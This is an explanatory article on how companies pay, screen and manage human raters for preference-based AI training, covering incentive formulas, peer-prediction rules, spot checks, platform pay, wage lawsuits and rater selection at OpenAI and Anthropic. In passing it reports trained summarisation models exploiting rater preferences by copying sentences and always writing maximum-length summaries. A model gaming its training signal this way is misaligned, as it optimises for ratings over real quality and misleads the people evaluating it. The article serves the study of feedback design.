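| Clear image labels | 0.92 | $1.96 | $0.62 | $35 |
| Comparisons on which a careful rater and the expert agree 73% of the time | 0.46 | $3.91 | −$0.36 | $113 |
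| Near-even comparisons, on which careful people split 70–30 | 0.16 | $11.25 | −$4.03 | $352 |

The swing is one standard deviation, so in roughly one week out of six the rater's pay will fall short of $962 by more than that amount. With near-even comparisons, a rater who works just as hard every week would therefore earn less than $610 in those weeks. Each checked item stands for ten, so a single disagreement with the expert costs the rater $112.50.

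The lower two rows also require the rater to pay the company for each disagreement. The formula sets no minimum pay, but a company can hardly charge its raters. If it instead pays nothing for a disagreement and keeps the same reward for agreement, its average cost rises from $2.41 to $2.77 per item in the middle row and to $6.44 in the bottom row.

Raters who dislike risk will want still more. Under a linear contract, the shortfall is inversely proportional to n × I, where I is the information in one check:

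I = c²/(1 − c²η²)

At an effort level of 0.9, this comes to about 2.7 for the image labels, 0.26 for the 73% comparisons and 0.026 for the near-even ones. To reduce the cost of risk to the same level as for image labels, the company would need about ten times as many checks for the 73% comparisons and about a hundred times as many for the near-even ones.

Paying raters for making the same choice when a pair is repeated may cost less. If careful raters do so 90% of the time, c is 0.8 and the reward falls to $2.25. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn this bonus most reliably. Gold questions also have a high c, but basing pay on them draws raters' care towards the obvious pairs. Either measure can reduce the bonus a company needs to offer, but the company may then be paying for something other than good judgement.

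### Advertised rates and actual earnings

In late 2026, platforms advertised very different rates for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates in public listings between 7 November and 4 December. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For English-language work, platform medians ranged from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. The site is a commercial job board, and its figures cover many kinds of AI training besides preference comparisons. They also don't show how many hours people get.

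Location also affects pay. According to Infobae, the Yale researcher Julián Posada wrote in *Rest of World* that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertised up to $180 an hour for US doctors to evaluate AI answers. It offered up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. AFP reported that the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education.

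Actual earnings can be much lower than the headline rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% waited more than eight hours. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who waited eight hours a week without pay would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. The union campaigns for these workers, and its sample included other jobs such as rating search results, so the figures are not an estimate for RLHF raters in general.

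More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A communications expert whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria said the client on her project sharply cut the time for each task, and she got no pay for assignments that ran over. Meanwhile, the number of workers tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks.

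Her account is anonymous, but others are similar. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, and almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work came back under another name at $16 an hour.

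Dzieza also described how people waited for work. In a passage in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), workers were relieved by a 7 p.m. announcement of new tasks. One asked how long the tasks would last, to decide whether to sleep. Nobody answered, and the workers exchanged tips on staying awake. Fatigue makes careful work harder. In the worked example above, doubling a rater's cost of effort would cut their effort from 0.9 to 0.45 for the same reward.

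### Withheld pay and lawsuits

Some workers say they were never paid. One in India told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that he had compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for about three days, five hours a day. He had earned roughly $20 to $30, or at most $2 an hour, when the company suspended his account for breaching its policy. He said it never paid him and gave no proper answer when he asked why. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch about allegations of wage theft but did not answer its specific questions, so it remains unclear what the alleged breach was.

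According to Posada's essay, Outlier's terms allow it to delay or suspend payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. A company needs some power like this to deal with fraud, and the threat of losing pay can encourage careful work. But in Ho and colleagues' formula, the threat works only if workers believe better work is more likely to be accepted. If the company seems to suspend careful and careless raters equally often, the threat lowers their expected pay without giving them a reason to read more closely.

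Several disputes have reached the courts. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, in San Francisco, workers claimed unpaid wages and expenses. Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the hiring company HireArt and several executives agreed to settle for $12.5 million. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. The settlement is not a finding against them. Bianet describes the settlement as broader than Infobae does, including claims about unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm. Infobae reports that the court had given preliminary approval but had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. Up to about $4.2 million would go to the workers' lawyers.

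In *White v. Mercor*, filed in Texas, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor wrongly classified doctors, lawyers and engineers as contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours and monitoring their screens. They also accuse the company of deducting hours before paying people. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. On 12 November, the court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss, Infobae reports, but it had not published the text of the ruling by 16 November. Surge AI also faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification, according to Bianet.

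## Can payments make honest answers the best strategy?

Quality bonuses usually depend on something the company already trusts, such as an expert's judgement or the answer to a gold question. Peer prediction payment rules need neither. A rater's pay depends on how their answers relate statistically to other raters' answers, and the designers choose the formula so that careful, honest judging should earn the most. Most of these rules assume that raters care about money and effort but not about what the model learns.

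### Paying raters to agree

The simplest rule is to pay two raters $1 each whenever they choose the same response. Careful raters who agree 73% of the time earn an average of 73 cents per comparison. But if both raters see the responses in the same positions, two people who always choose the one on the left earn the full dollar every time without reading anything.

Paying for agreement also discourages honest answers that are likely to be unpopular. In the landlord example, a rater who looks up the 30-day deadline may expect 80% of colleagues to miss the flaw and choose A. Answering A would then earn 80 cents on average, and B only 20 cents. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same temptation in paper reviewing. A reviewer who expects colleagues to call nearly every submission acceptable may call a weak one acceptable too.

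### Subtracting agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to stop paying for blind agreement. The simplest version of their rule works like this:

1. The company gives two raters one comparison in common, and gives each of them another comparison that the other doesn't see.
2. If they give the same answer to the shared comparison, each gets one point.
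3. If their answers to the two separate comparisons also match, each loses one point.

Answers to unrelated comparisons can match only through luck or habit, so the third step estimates how often the two raters would agree without looking at the content. Suppose the software puts the better response on the left half the time, shows both raters the same layout and records each answer as "left" or "right". On average, two raters who behave the same way then score as follows:

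| What both raters do | Agreement on the shared comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with care | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Always pick the response on the left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer response | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest judging is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by changing only their own behaviour. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more, even when raters differ in skill. Their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort can do no better than guess, so it doesn't cover the length shortcut in the last row.

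The reward for care also depends on how careful the other rater is. A rater who guesses on half the comparisons scores about 0.12 when paired with a careful rater, and doubles that score by becoming careful too. If the other rater also guesses half the time, becoming careful raises the score from about 0.06 to about 0.12, which is half the gain.

Luck matters a lot in the short run, because a rater can only score −1, 0 or 1 on each comparison. Over 100 comparisons, a careful rater can expect about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. The company must keep raters from learning who their partner is, or the two could agree on their answers in advance.

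### When everyone uses the same shortcut

The length shortcut is an example of a general problem that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown identified in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). They were mainly interested in students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance. These cues may have little to do with quality, but all the graders see the same ones and can use them to give matching grades.

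For example, suppose careful raters choose the longer response 60% of the time. One rater's average score then depends on what the others do:

| What the rater does | Score if the others judge with care | Score if the others pick the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with care | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Always picks the longer response | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A rater earns the most by judging carefully if the other raters do the same. If the others choose by length, a careful rater does more work for a fifth of the score. Once a quarter of the others choose by length, joining them earns slightly more than judging carefully, even before counting the effort saved. This can happen without raters conspiring, because they can all see which response is longer.

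The company can't solve the problem by making points more valuable. In the landlord comparison, careful judging takes about five minutes more than a glance, which is worth $1.67 at $20 an hour. When a rater's colleagues are careful, judging carefully adds 0.13 points, so each point has to be worth at least $12.80 to cover the extra time. At that value, the careful rater earns $2.94 on average, compared with $2 for six minutes at the hourly rate. If points are worth more than that, the extra time matters less, but the reward for choosing by length also rises, so the tipping point stays at about a quarter.

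Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and doesn't require the company to know in advance how those reports should be distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which all raters would be better off reporting a worthless cue. The proof uses a cue with the same statistical pattern as careful judgements. Raters earn the same for reporting either one, because payment depends only on the reports, and reporting the cue takes less effort.

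A company that knows about a particular shortcut can make it unprofitable. It could record each answer as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right", and shuffle the sides separately for each rater. Two people who always pick the longer response would then match on every comparison, shared or not, and score 0. Careful raters would match on unrelated comparisons 52% of the time and still score 0.21. But raters could switch to another cue, such as bullet points or a confident tone, which the company would also have to anticipate.

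### Why spot checks can work better alone

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks, in which a trusted person judges some of the same items. Under the simplest version, the company pays a fixed amount for unchecked work and a bonus when a checked answer matches the trusted one. Raters then have no reason to care what their colleagues do. They should judge carefully if

chance of a check × (expected bonus with care − expected bonus with the shortcut) ≥ cost of care

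Suppose the bonus is $50, careful raters match the expert 73% of the time, and raters who choose by length match 60% of the time. Care then raises the expected bonus on a checked comparison by $6.50. For that gain to cover the $1.67 cost of care, the company has to check about 26% of comparisons.

In this example, using peer prediction on the unchecked comparisons more than doubles the number of checks needed. If a point is worth $12.80 and everyone else chooses by length, a rater who starts judging carefully loses 0.40 points, or $5.12, on each unchecked comparison. The checks have to make up for this loss as well as the effort of judging carefully, so the company needs to check about 58% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive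 equilibrium.

However, they counted the cost of checks but not of bonuses, because they were thinking of rewards such as course marks or virtual badges. Paid raters need money, and in the example where 26% of comparisons are checked, the bonuses alone would average about $9.40 per comparison. Clear-cut questions would be much cheaper. If careful raters get 98% of these right and raters who choose by length get half right, the company has to check only 7% of comparisons and pays about $3.40 per comparison in bonuses. But raters may then recognise the clear-cut questions and answer only those carefully.

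Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, considered random checks too wasteful for large projects. They prove that under their own rule, even a small chance that a reliable person has judged each item makes careful honesty essentially the only equilibrium. This again assumes that raters who make no effort can only guess. In practice, though, Gao and colleagues reported that a grading system based on spot checks worked well over three years of a large class.

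### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that can reward minority opinions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the raters in the landlord comparison predict on average that 30% will choose B, but 40% do. Answering B scores ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, while answering A scores ln(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15. The rater who spotted the doubtful deadline scores higher by answering honestly, even though most raters chose A. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

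The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who has found the flaw will probably expect more votes for B than a rater who missed it. The average prediction includes raters who missed the flaw, so a rater who found it expects B to get more votes than predicted and has a reason to answer B. A rater who prefers A likewise expects A to get more votes than predicted.

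Dasgupta and Ghosh explain that Prelec's guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question, whereas many preference pairs get only one vote. A later version works for small groups, but it pays raters the maximum if they all give the same answer, regardless of what they think. Asking for predictions also adds a second question to every comparison.

### Rules designed for comparisons

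Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule under which each rater needs to compare only one pair. The rule scores that choice against two colleagues' choices on related pairs. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and a rater chooses A over B. One colleague compares B with C, and another compares A with C. The rater gains two points if the colleagues' choices imply the order A, C, B, loses two if they imply B, C, A, and gets nothing otherwise.

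The rule works if the rater's own preference for A makes it more likely that others will rank A high and B low. Chen and colleagues derive this from an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then more than 70% must prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies this assumption and gives 78% here. The rule also requires that, before judging the two responses, raters have no reason to expect either one to win.

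This last condition may fail when opinions are polarised. Chen and colleagues give the example of an early buyer of new phones who wants the latest features. If the scoring depends on two people who mainly want a cheap and reliable phone, the early buyer may do better by lying. The rule can also add work, because the company needs votes on the related pairs. Chen and colleagues' general construction requires up to six times as many pairs.

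Length remains a problem because raters can use it to rank any three responses consistently. If everyone picks the longer response, C lies between A and B a third of the time, and the rater never loses points. The average score is two-thirds of a point, the same as for a group that agrees perfectly about quality.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) extend this work to raters who rank several responses, as the InstructGPT raters did. For each pair of responses, a rater gains a point if another rater ranked them in the same order and loses one if not. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so careful raters who agree on 73% of them score about 17 points on average. The researchers suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater so that raters can't all submit the same fixed order.

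Under the paper's assumptions, honest ranking gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. Other rules often guarantee only the highest average score, which may not be enough for a rater who dislikes risk or needs a minimum score to be rehired. But two raters who rank by length would get all 36 points, and the authors acknowledge that their rule works less well when raters can coordinate on such cues.

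Neither study tested its rule on paid raters, so neither shows whether the payments would make people judge more carefully. The 2024 study used sushi rankings that people had already made, and selected 249 people who fitted its assumptions fairly well. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half when the researchers replaced their answers with coin flips. The 2026 study used simulated raters and the sushi data, and found that a person's payment fell as the researchers scrambled their ranking.

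In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed another scheme, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Their model includes both effort and honesty, and the scheme is meant partly to prevent raters from settling into an equilibrium in which nobody judges the content. They had not yet proved that the scheme had the properties they wanted, but wrote in the workshop abstract that they hoped to.

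### Did people respond as the theory predicts?

Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 experiment tested such ideas on paid workers. The two most successful schemes each raised the number of correct answers by a little under a quarter. One was a version of the truth serum, and in the other, workers were told they could be paid less if they disagreed with their peers.

Workers may have improved without understanding the payment rules. Most people couldn't work out in a few minutes why honesty maximises a truth serum score, which involves logarithms and other people's predictions. Some workers may have just believed that honest answers would pay best. Both schemes also prompted people to think about how others would answer, and this alone may have made them read more closely. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask one group to predict other people's answers without any extra pay.

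Other experiments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three studies, including Shaw's, in which people answered truthfully, and one from 2014 in which participants colluded on uninformative answers. A short experiment may make a payment rule look more robust than it is, because raters who work on a project for months have time to learn what pays and tell each other.

### Raters who want to change the model

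A rater who cares what the model learns may be willing to lose money to influence it. If each point is worth $12.80, a careful rater who reports the opposite of every judgement lowers their average score from 0.23 to −0.23 and loses about $5.90 per comparison. That would deter most people, but perhaps not someone with strong political views or a commercial interest. If many raters share the same aim, they will agree with one another and may lose nothing.

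Exaggerating an answer can work better than reversing it. Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be about legal questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company trains it to match the average. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 8 and 8, which average 5.6. If one of the raters who want 8 answers 10 instead, the average rises to 6.0, closer to what that rater wants. If both of them answer 10 and the raters who want 3 and 4 answer 0, the average is 5.0. Nobody can then gain by changing their own answer, but the company does not learn the true average.

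A rater can't exaggerate a preference in a single comparison, but can do so over many. Suppose that in a large set of similar pairs, nine of ten raters choose the more cautious response half the time, and the tenth sincerely prefers it 70% of the time. The cautious responses then get 52% of the votes, which gives a reward gap of 0.08. If the tenth rater always votes for caution, the cautious responses get 55% of the votes and the gap rises to 0.20.

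### Medians and changing weights

One remedy is to use the median instead of the average. The median of the five honest answers is 5, and it stays at 5 when the people who want 8 answer 10. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, presents this as a way to make voting strategy-proof, so nobody can gain by misreporting. It works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it.

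Without such a restriction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategy-proof rule that can choose among three or more options must let one person decide the outcome. A model's behaviour varies in tone, caution, level of detail and many other ways, and people's preferences about these may not line up along a single scale.

Taking the median also loses information. It would still be 5 if the two most cautious raters wanted 6 instead of 8. If those two were the only lawyers in the group, the company might want to know how strongly they disagreed with the others.

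*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the median to RLHF. The method estimates a separate reward function from each rater's comparisons and takes the median of these estimates, using pessimistic values to allow for uncertainty. This makes training approximately strategy-proof, but the paper also proves that protection against manipulation reduces how well the model serves the raters as a group. In the worst case, with k raters, any fully strategy-proof method performs k times worse than the best possible policy. The company also needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their preferences separately.

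Hao and Duan (2024) argue that averaging raters' feedback can't identify the most accurate rater, so its errors keep accumulating. Their model instead adjusts each rater's weight over time according to accuracy, so a rater who misreports now risks having less influence later. A company using this method needs some later evidence of who was right, which is often missing for preference comparisons. It could also give less weight to honest raters with unusual tastes.

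### Charging people for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers charging for influence over how a language model is fine-tuned. In its setup, several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, pay a company to fine-tune one shared model. Each group reports how much it values every possible response, and the company maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for changing the original model.

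Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating. A group that places some value on every response but prefers some to others can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report.

For example, suppose a model initially gives responses A and B equally often. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and Group 2 values them the other way round. If both groups are honest, their preferences cancel out and the model doesn't change. If Group 1 instead claims to value B at 0, and the company uses a standard penalty for drift, the model gives A 62% of the time.

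The remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss its report causes to everyone else, including any increase in the penalty. Applied to this example, it gives:

| What Group 1 reports about B | Chance that the model gives A | Value to Group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its true value, 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| No value at all | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

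Without the charge, lying raises Group 1's value from 0.75 to 0.81. With it, honesty leaves the group better off.

This arrangement suits customers who are buying a model, but it would be difficult to use with paid raters. The company would have to put a monetary value on each rater's interest in the model's behaviour and deduct the charge from their wages. Raters who judge pairs for $20 an hour have not agreed to pay for influence, and wealthier raters could buy more of it.

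### Do paid raters try to steer models?

These models show how raters could gain by misreporting, but they don't show that raters actually misreport. Sun and colleagues found profitable misreporting strategies in experiments with real language models, but the researchers chose the reports themselves. The Stanford chapter mentions that raters may answer strategically if they think certain patterns will benefit them, but it gives no example of raters doing so.

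The anonymous contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst output gave a first-hand account of dishonest rating. The contractor described sabotage, though, not an attempt to train the model toward a particular view.

Most paid raters have little reason to steer a model by rating dishonestly. One of 40 equally productive raters supplies only 2.5% of the votes, may not know which model the data will train, and risks losing the job if caught. Steering is more plausible when only a few people rate a contested topic, or when volunteers take part because they care about the outcome.

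Strategic exaggeration would be hard to prove from the ratings alone. A company might notice that a rater agrees with colleagues on recipes and travel plans but always votes the same way on immigration. That rater could be exaggerating to influence the model, or could sincerely prefer those answers.

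## Who should be recruited, and what keeps them engaged?

In 2020 OpenAI put much more work into choosing raters, training them and talking to them than it had before. The year before, its summarisation model had learned to copy whole sentences. In an account of the 2020 project, OpenAI wrote that the earlier raters had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought average, and that this had affected the quality of the trained models.

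### From a supplier to a managed team

In 2019 Scale AI had supplied the raters and looked for poor ones. For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they judged. It still found them through outside firms: Scale, a similar service called Lionbridge, and the freelancing site Upwork. But the researchers now dealt with the raters directly, in four steps:

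1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New raters did a paid training round. After some comparisons, they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.
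3. During the main job, the team tracked how often raters agreed with one another and showed them cases where they differed.
4. The researchers occasionally judged the same comparisons as the raters. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the worst.

Raters could ask questions and discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements with a rater on a video call.

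They also watched for gradual changes in raters' standards. Most batches included some comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the same early model. If raters began to choose the human summary more or less often, their criteria might have shifted.

Raters and researchers agreed much more often in 2020 than in 2019. But the team had changed many things at once, including the models, the raters' training and the number of summaries in each comparison, so nobody can tell how much each change helped.

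The new raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries of the maximum length. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but 65% once the researchers controlled for length. Raters could have preferred longer summaries without being careless, because a longer summary can cover more of the source and the instructions gave conciseness less weight than accuracy.

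### Screening tests and small teams

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted raters who would recognise harmful text and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several responses to a prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
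- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6, but used their judgement to make the final choice. They included the last question because they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

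The researchers kept the team to about 40 raters so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. The researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing.

It isn't clear how much the screening achieved. OpenAI hired a separate group of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. However, OpenAI designed the test largely to find people who notice sensitive content, and overall agreement doesn't measure that.

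The raters for *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had to follow long explanations and check them against quoted sources. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree. Ten came from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI. Each candidate did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand.

Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data. A comparison took about ten minutes, and a demonstration, in which a contractor answered a question using the browser, took about fifteen. If those five also worked about half the hours, each spent roughly 500 hours on the project. That is long enough to learn the criteria well, but the model also depends heavily on each of them. If one of the five guessed on half of their comparisons, average effort in the pool would fall from 1 to 0.95, four times the drop if one of 40 equally productive raters did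 the same.

The InstructGPT and WebGPT teams both surveyed their raters. All 19 InstructGPT raters who replied were glad to have done the job and 17 thought the pay was fair, though six found the work repetitive. WebGPT's raters gave similar answers, but the survey covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it left out those who gave up early. Nakano and colleagues also asked raters whether they had found shortcuts for working faster. Honest answers could reveal habits that gold questions and repeats miss, but raters may answer honestly only if they trust the company not to punish them.

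### Why Anthropic did not filter for agreement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose its raters differently for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The raters talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing.

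Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where the researchers invited experienced workers in the United States. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept the people whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge the replies well. Reading the conversations was also easier than checking the choices.

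They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more intensive checking and filtering.

Anthropic kept in touch with its chosen raters by email and on Slack. When they pointed out that one type of model replied more slowly, the company raised their pay. It also hired people on Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. It found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations there, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

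The researchers later found that their own choices matched the raters' only about 63% of the time, which they considered poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, although they could have clicked the links to check. The researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected them to check many facts.

Even so, the reward models learned a good deal from these choices. The researchers tested them on comparisons they had written earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the reward models did far better than language models that had not learned from the raters. Unfiltered ratings can therefore be useful, although this test doesn't show whether filtered ones would have been better. Filtering by agreement had not helped OpenAI's summarisation team.

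The benefit of combining raters' judgments is easiest to see when several people judge the same pair. In the summarisation project, on pairs judged by several people, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. When each pair gets only one vote, the reward model has to combine the opinions of people who judged different but similar pairs.

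### Skill, effort or resemblance?

A candidate who agrees with the researchers may be skilled or careful, or may simply have similar tastes. Suppose a company gives candidates 40 comparisons and accepts those who match the researchers on at least 30. The audit formula, (1 + cη)/2, gives these results:

| Candidate | c | Effort (η) | Average match rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with tastes close to the researchers' | 0.46 | 1 | 73% | about 47% |
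| Careful, with different tastes | 0.30 | 1 | 65% | about 12% |
| Tastes close to the researchers', but guesses on about a third of comparisons | 0.46 | 0.65 | 65% | about 12% |

The company can't tell the last two candidates apart by their scores. A screening test probably reveals little about effort, because most candidates will try hard when they know a job depends on it. Their scores will then differ mainly because of skill and taste. The company can't tell from the test whether a successful candidate will still look up the landlord's 30-day deadline six weeks later.

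Training can make the test fairer to people with different tastes. OpenAI's summarisation team explained its choices to new raters, which gave them a chance to learn a standard that wasn't their own. Anyone who still disagreed after that was either unable or unwilling to apply the standard.

To test how much their reward models depended on particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so individual tastes mattered only a little within the team. But OpenAI had selected the team partly for agreement with its researchers, so its members were probably fairly similar, and people who failed the screening test might have been harder to predict.

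Whether a company should recruit raters who resemble its researchers depends on what it wants the raters to do. Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement, so resemblance is an advantage. Coyne sees Anthropic's project as a search for evidence, because raters gave their own views of what was helpful or harmful. Removing raters who disagreed with the researchers would have lost some of that evidence.

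Coyne finds inconsistencies in both projects. OpenAI wanted raters who understood the sensitivities of different groups, but also favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers about what was sensitive. In Coyne's reading, Anthropic used its Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed the researchers' opinions into the raters' judgements. Anthropic describes other purposes for the channel in its account of the hiring, such as making sure pay was fair.

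Coyne recommends separate groups of raters for different kinds of question:

| Question | Whom to recruit | Agreement that is a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who can apply the designers' preferences | With the designers |
| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | People with medical knowledge | Between raters |
| Would the public find this song lyric offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | None |
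| Should a chatbot take a side on a political controversy? | A random, representative sample whose decision the developer agrees to respect | None |

For the landlord comparison, a company could ask a housing lawyer whether the 30-day claim is true, its own trained contractors which answer has the right tone, and a sample of tenants which answer they would rather receive. As Coyne acknowledges, someone must still decide how much each judgement counts.

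Neither OpenAI's raters nor Anthropic's were representative of the public. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters did not represent everyone who would use the models.

### Crowds, experts, volunteers and users

Each source of raters has different strengths:

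| Source | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms | Many people, quickly and cheaply | Skill and training vary |
| Long-term contractors | Time to learn the criteria and ask questions | The model may reflect a small group's tastes |
| Domain experts | Can find errors that others miss | Expensive and scarce |
| Volunteers | Interested in the project, and need no wages | Often unlike the general public |
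| Ordinary users | Know what they wanted from the answer | Have no duty to read carefully |

Crowd workers and well-educated contractors are overlapping groups. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides for survey researchers, lists Surge AI as a source of crowd workers, and most of WebGPT's well-educated contractors also came from Surge AI.

Experts can do careful work better without costing more. A rater on $20 an hour who spends six minutes on the landlord comparison costs $2. A housing lawyer on $60 an hour costs the same if she needs only two minutes because she already knows that the deadline varies. She also has less to gain from skipping the check. But if the lawyer were comparing two birthday poems, the company would pay three times as much per minute for no obvious benefit.

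Companies without enough experts can let raters skip what they don't understand. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to do this. But skipping is also an easy way to avoid work. Nakano and colleagues let raters flag a question that made no sense and skip the comparison, but removed the option late in the project because they felt raters were overusing it.

Researchers could test the value of expertise with MultiPref, the dataset in which Kaufmann and colleagues studied response times. Each comparison has two votes from ordinary crowd workers and two from workers with relevant expertise. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among all four, so their results don't show whether the experts' votes were more useful. For a fair test, researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's votes and score both models on questions with known answers as well as on matters of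 taste. Scoring them only against experts' preferences would unfairly favor the model trained on experts' votes.

Volunteers have supplied ratings on a large scale. In 2023 the OpenAssistant project released a collection of conversations with about 460,000 quality ratings, the work of more than 13,500 volunteers. In a survey of the contributors, nearly nine in ten were men, and the median age was 26. Volunteers like these may be careful because they are enthusiastic, but they aren't typical of the wider population.

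Users can judge an answer against their own situation, an advantage that even experts lack. A tenant who asks about a deposit, for example, knows what has already happened and whether the answer helps. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, particularly as people ask chatbots about more subjects that hired raters don't know. Anthropic's raters had part of this advantage because they wrote their own messages to the model.

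Cai and Li filter out careless users by applying an algorithm to people's choices between a stronger and a weaker model. The algorithm starts with a guess about how common attentive users are and calculates how likely each user is to be one. It then uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing much.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that half of all users are attentive, and that attentive users choose the stronger model's response 70% of the time while the rest choose at random. Someone who picks the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons is then about 84% likely to be attentive, while someone who picks it in 10 of 20 is about 15% likely.

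Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models in their experiments. But like a screening test, it can exclude careful users who have unusual taste. A user who reads closely and likes the weaker model's short, plain answers may choose each model half the time and have their feedback discarded. When the stronger model's advantage varies between users, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for their prompts.

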